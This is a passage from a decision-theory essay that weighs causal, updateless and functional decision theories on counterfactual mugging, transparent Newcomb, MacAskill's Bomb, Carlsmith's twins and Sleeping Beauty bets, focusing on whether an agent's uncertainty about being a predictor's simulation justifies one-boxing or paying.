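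Taylor's theorem linking the causal reasoner to the updateless policy doesn't settle the question either. The theorem's states can include an altered copy if it still follows the agent's policy, but not an l-zombie, because l-zombies are never run. Taylor acknowledges that it isn't clear how to extend the analysis to problems where the agent should also be updateless about logic, such as one where the agent can simulate the predictor.

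## Does doubting the evidence solve these problems or replace them?

A causal reasoner who pays in counterfactual mugging thinks the coin may have landed heads. But Nesov asked what an agent should do when it knows the coin landed tails. Critics therefore accuse the causal reasoner of changing the question. The same complaint applies to transparent Newcomb, where the agent is supposed to know that the large box is full.

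### The objection step by step

1. The agent knows that the coin fell tails, or that the large box is full.
2. It knows this because an honest predictor said so, or because it can see the money.
3. A causal reasoner makes the sacrifice only if it gives some credence to heads, or to the real box still being empty.
4. An agent with that credence doesn't know what step 1 says it knows.
5. So a causal reasoner who makes the sacrifice isn't facing the problem as stated.

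Step 3 follows from the causal formula, because an agent that is sure of tails sees only a loss of $100. Step 4 is also hard to dispute, since the causal reasoner who pays usually gives heads a credence of about one half. A defender has to argue that steps 1 and 2 require knowledge that the agent can't have.

The objection has some force even in ordinary Newcomb. Neal requires participants to be confident that they understand the setup, including that the predictor filled the boxes before they chose. Someone who might be the copy can't be confident of that. Neal accepts that a strict reader could rule out the simulation case for this reason, but says nearly perfect prediction would then be impossible, because he thinks only a detailed simulation could be that accurate.

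He also sets aside a doubt he thinks would be serious in reality, that the whole episode might exist only on the predictor's computer, with no real participant and no prize. This doubt wouldn't change the causal verdict if it lowered the agent's credence in being the real participant and in being a useful copy by the same proportion. The expected gain and expected loss from taking one box would then shrink equally in proportion, so taking one box would still be better.

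### Does the predictor lie?

One LessWrong writer complained that the supposedly trustworthy Omega lies to its copies, both about the coin in the mugging and in Newcomb's problem, where it tells the copy that it has already made its decision. The writer added that a predictor who runs no copy still has to estimate how the agent would react to a false statement from a source it trusts. But a predictor can estimate that reaction without lying to anyone.

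Honesty matters less in transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker than in counterfactual mugging, because the predictor can show a simulated copy a full box, and the driver can show a simulated copy the town, without saying anything.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor that is honest even with the copies it simulates has to predict the agent's choice in some other way, and a causal reasoner who knows this keeps the $100. If the predictor is honest only with real people, the agent can trust the predictor only if the agent already knows that it is real.

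A reader of the complaint suggested that Omega could say it is either simulating the agent or facing it in reality. In the mugging, it could say, "Either the coin fell tails, or I am simulating you to learn what you would do on tails." This would be true for both the copy and the real agent. If Omega runs one copy, and only on heads, the causal gain from paying is still $4,950, and an updateless reasoner still pays. But Omega avoids the lie by openly giving up step 1, since the agent no longer knows that the coin fell tails.

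### What can an agent know if it might be a copy?

Demski replies to the objection by drawing on the puzzle of a perfect predictor in transparent Newcomb, which an agent can't escape even by sometimes experimenting. He thinks the natural solution is for the agent to be unsure whether it is in the predictor's simulation.

He adds that standard diagrams of decision problems can't represent this solution. In them, the agent accepts an observation as fact before choosing, so it can't observe something and still doubt it. But an agent that learns from what it sees needs that doubt to act like an updateless one.

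If the predictor works by showing a full box to copies that can't tell they are copies, an agent who understands this can't know that the box in front of it is full. It can be certain only that it seems to see a full box. The problem description may specify that the money is real, but the agent doesn't have access to that description. The agent's uncertainty answers the charge that the causal reasoner is ignoring its evidence. But it doesn't show that the original problem involved copies, and a critic can let the agent know that the box is full by giving the predictor some other method.

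Chris Leong, who wrote the forum post on transparent Newcomb and the erasure framing, said that reading "you see a full box" loosely, so that a simulation may be the one seeing it, needs a justification. His justification was that if the predictor is perfect, the literal reading leaves the agent nothing to decide.

Leong didn't accept that every accurate simulation of an agent is that agent. He argued that if he promised to sell someone a CD signed by Michael Jackson and forged the signature himself, he would have lied even if the CD were identical to a real one down to the atoms. A reader replied that there is no sharp boundary between a person and a simulation, since someone's neurons could be replaced with tiny machines one at a time and the result moved into software. Leong allowed that the boundary might be fuzzy.

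The causal calculation doesn't depend on who is right about this. The agent can be unsure whether it is the copy without being the same person as the copy, just as a buyer who can't tell a forged signature from a real one should be unsure which they have. Leong's distinction matters more for deciding whether "you" in the original problem was meant to include a copy.

### An agent that is certain it is real

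If the agent has proof that it is real, the effect on counterfactual mugging depends on whether a simulated copy could have the same proof.

| How the predictor forecasts | Is certainty of being real justified? | Causal reasoner | Updateless reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a copy that has the same evidence, and neither has proof | No | Pays | Pays |
| With a copy that lacks the real agent's proof | Yes | Pays only without proof | Pays only without proof |
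| With a copy that has a false proof | No | Pays if it thinks this likely enough | Pays |
| Accurately, without any copy | Yes | Refuses | Pays |

In the second row, only the copy pays, as happened when an unaltered copy could work out the digit of pi. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about ordinary Newcomb. If the copy could read on the wall that it was a copy, it could take one box and the real agent could then take both, for $1,001,000. The forecast would be wrong, so a predictor who wants to be accurate has to keep the copy from finding out.

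When the agent is justifiably certain that it is real, the two reasoners disagree only in the last row, and they disagree in the same way about the full box and the driver's fare. By making these sacrifices, the updateless reasoner violates what the philosopher Will MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who knows exactly what each option will yield should take the best one. A causal reasoner who makes a sacrifice because it might be the copy doesn't violate this principle, since it doesn't know what its options will yield.

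*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 blog post, claims this certainty for the agent directly. It argues that its writer knows he isn't a simulated algorithm because he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that consciousness would then be a noticeable difference between the agent and the simulation, so the simulation would predict the agent badly. Another said that the stipulation amounts to denying that predictors are possible.

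Both replies go too far. An unconscious simulation could still output "I am conscious, so I am real" and then choose as the agent does. Its choice would accurately predict the agent's, even though its claim about itself was false. It would resemble an l-zombie, except that a computer actually runs it. If being conscious does give the agent evidence that it is real, the causal reasoner refuses to pay.

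### A bomb in plain sight

The 2026 post also uses MacAskill's case Bomb, in which the predictor does run a simulation. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. She erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and her note says she predicted Right. According to the post, functional decision theory recommends Left, because agents disposed to take Left almost never find a bomb there. The post calls this crazy, since the agent can see the bomb.

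A causal reasoner could wonder whether it is the simulation. Suppose the copy also sees the bomb and the note, and cares about what happens to the real agent. Value the agent's life at $10 million. An agent that expects to take Right has a credence of 1/2 in being the copy. Taking Left as the copy would save the real agent $100, while taking it as the real agent would be fatal. The gain from taking Left is:

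0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $9,999,900 = −$4,999,900

So an agent settled on Right stays with Right. An agent settled on Left is almost certain that it is the copy, because the predictor would then leave the real box empty. If the copy took Right, the predictor would plant a bomb and the real agent, still settled on Left, would set it off. This agent therefore gains almost $10 million by taking Left. Both policies are ratifiable, though Left is the better one to choose in advance because it avoids the $100 fee and carries almost no risk of death.

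A causal reasoner that is unsure whether it is the copy could therefore take either box. One that is certain it is real takes Right, whatever policy it expected to follow.

### Carlsmith's twins

A commenter on the 2026 post recommended an example of Carlsmith's as evidence against causal decision theory. Two identical, deterministic AI systems are far apart and receive the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They must make the same choice, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. A causal reasoner takes the $1,000, because its choice has no effect on its twin.

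A twin's uncertainty about which one it is doesn't help, because either twin is $1,000 richer if it takes the $1,000, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it is crazy for the twins to take the money, and concludes that doubts about identity can't save causal decision theory in general. He also gives versions where each twin knows which one it is, because their hats are different colours or because one wants a flourishing utopia and the other wants paperclips.

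Neal considers the same payoffs in a story about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has arranged a payment of $1 million to the other and can replace it with $1,000 for herself. He thinks each should take the $1,000, though Alice and Sue aren't exact duplicates. For artificial agents, he isn't sure that two identical programs with identical inputs would be two conscious beings.

Carlsmith's example depends on the twins being selfish. If both cared about their combined wealth, a causal reasoner would send the million because that adds $999,000 to the total. The simulation argument has the same problem when the copies are selfish, as earlier calculations showed. Carlsmith objects that blaming the twins' selfishness criticizes what the agent wants, whereas a decision theory is supposed to advise agents whatever they want.

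A commenter on the 2026 post thinks selfishness of this kind is a problem for every decision theory. Suppose someone is about to be copied, and one of the two will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Beforehand, the person wants the chooser to choose the two scoops for the other, since he may turn out to be either one. Afterwards, a selfish causal chooser takes the single scoop. The person's aims change once he knows which one he is, but this doesn't show that either aim is irrational.

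Carlsmith also doubts that simulations explain why people want to take one box. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem many times with toy money. The large box is full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both, however cleverly he tries to trick the predictor. By the time real money is at stake, the choice seems obvious to him without any thought of simulations. This is good evidence about his own reasons, but it gives a causal reasoner no grounds to give up the simulation argument, since a predictor that ran copies of him could produce the same record.

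### One choice that settles both

Functional decision theory supports the same sacrifices even when the agent is certain that it is real and not a simulation. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe an agent that asks which output of its decision function would give the best outcome, where the function may be running in several places. If the predictor's copy and the real agent run the same function, they produce the same output. An agent that sees a full box therefore compares $1,000,000 for leaving the small box with $1,000 for taking both.

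A causal reasoner influences only one of these outputs, as Cooper and colleagues noted, so it needs some credence that it is the copy to leave the small box. The functional reasoner can leave the small box even if it accepts that the money is real and that it is the real agent. It would do so even if the copy were not conscious, because the copy would still run the same function.

Functional reasoners sometimes disagree with updateless ones. In an example from the 2026 post, a predictor looks only at whether the agent had a professor who took both boxes. The functional reasoner takes both boxes because the predictor never used the reasoner's decision function.

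Critics say this theory depends on facts that may not exist. A decision function is a piece of mathematics, so its output couldn't have been different. To evaluate an act it won't choose, the agent must ask what other functions would have produced if its own had produced something impossible. The post also borrows MacAskill's argument about two calculators whose displays match except that one shows a minus sign wherever the other doesn't. They perform different calculations if the minus sign means "negative" on both, but the same calculation if it means "positive" on one and "negative" on the other. MacAskill argues that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right.

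A LessWrong commenter answered with a case where the connection can be proved. Two agents, one in a red room and one in a blue room, run the same program written in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. If nothing in their reasoning depends on which colour is which, one can prove that they both cooperate or both defect. This answers the objection for exact translations, but not for a forecaster who only reasons somewhat like the agent.

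The simulation argument avoids reasoning about mathematical impossibilities, because the copy's choice has ordinary effects on the predictor. But its defenders have to say which computations count as copies. In the discussion of Omega's honesty, one reader asked why a simulation should count but not a prediction, and how to treat imprecise or encrypted simulations. A computer running the agent in encrypted form might look like noise to everyone and still give the predictor the right answer. A functional reasoner has to decide whether the computer's output depends on the same function as its own choice, while a causal reasoner has to decide whether it could be the agent being simulated.

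### Should a causal reasoner want to pay?

Many defenders of the simulation argument count it as a success when a causal reasoner reaches the updateless policy. But in Nesov's game, an agent who pays on tails loses $100, and nobody receives the $10,000. Another LessWrong writer contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where an agent who takes one box as though it had committed to doing so finds that the predictor has rewarded it for that disposition. After tails in Nesov's game, an agent keeps its money by acting as though it had never made a commitment.

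*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defends making decisions using everything one has learned. DiGiovanni says that the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". If an agent can commit before the toss to paying, it should. But if it is "born into" the mugging after the coin has landed, he sees no reason for it to decide as though the coin had not yet been tossed.

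DiGiovanni defends evidential decision theory, so he faces a problem that causal reasoners can avoid. In a version of Sleeping Beauty, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking she can accept another, which loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so if she accepts every bet, she loses $5 either way. The original bets include a few extra cents to make each one attractive.

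An evidential reasoner who uses thirding accepts the waking bet because it treats one acceptance as a sign of the other, and so counts $10 on tails. Its expected value is then zero before the extra cents. A causal thirder counts only the $5 from the present bet:

2/3 × $5 − 1/3 × $20 ≈ −$3.33

It refuses and so avoids the certain loss. DiGiovanni agrees that this argument gives causal reasoners no reason to stop updating, but he thinks it is "bizarrely ad hoc" to choose beliefs to suit one's decision theory. He thinks a causal reasoner shouldn't adopt thirding merely because it leads to the updateless policy. The reasoner needs evidence about where it is, and if that evidence leads it to depart from the policy, it hasn't made a mistake.

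A commenter on DiGiovanni's post argued that agents who foresee problems like these would make themselves updateless, so most later agents would be updateless too. The commenter found it strange that a correct way of reasoning would be so rare in the long run. DiGiovanni replied that nobody had bound him the way those agents' earlier selves had bound them. The commenter then asked which earlier self should count. An adult who decides to become updateless might notice that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and act as though he had made it then. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that power.

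Whether the agent pays in the mugging depends on which earlier self's beliefs it uses. An agent that becomes updateless after hearing "tails", with the beliefs it has then, refuses this request but pays in future games. To pay now, it must use the beliefs it held before the toss. DiGiovanni also cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues that separate people can make reasonable choices that leave them all worse off. Hedden thinks the same is true of one person at different times, so a loss across a lifetime doesn't prove that any single choice was irrational.

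DiGiovanni's argument applies less directly to a causal reasoner who pays because it may be the copy. On tails, that agent also loses $100 for nothing, but it made the best choice it could without knowing whether it was the copy, like someone who insured a house that didn't burn down. The updateless agent pays even when it is certain that the coin landed tails.
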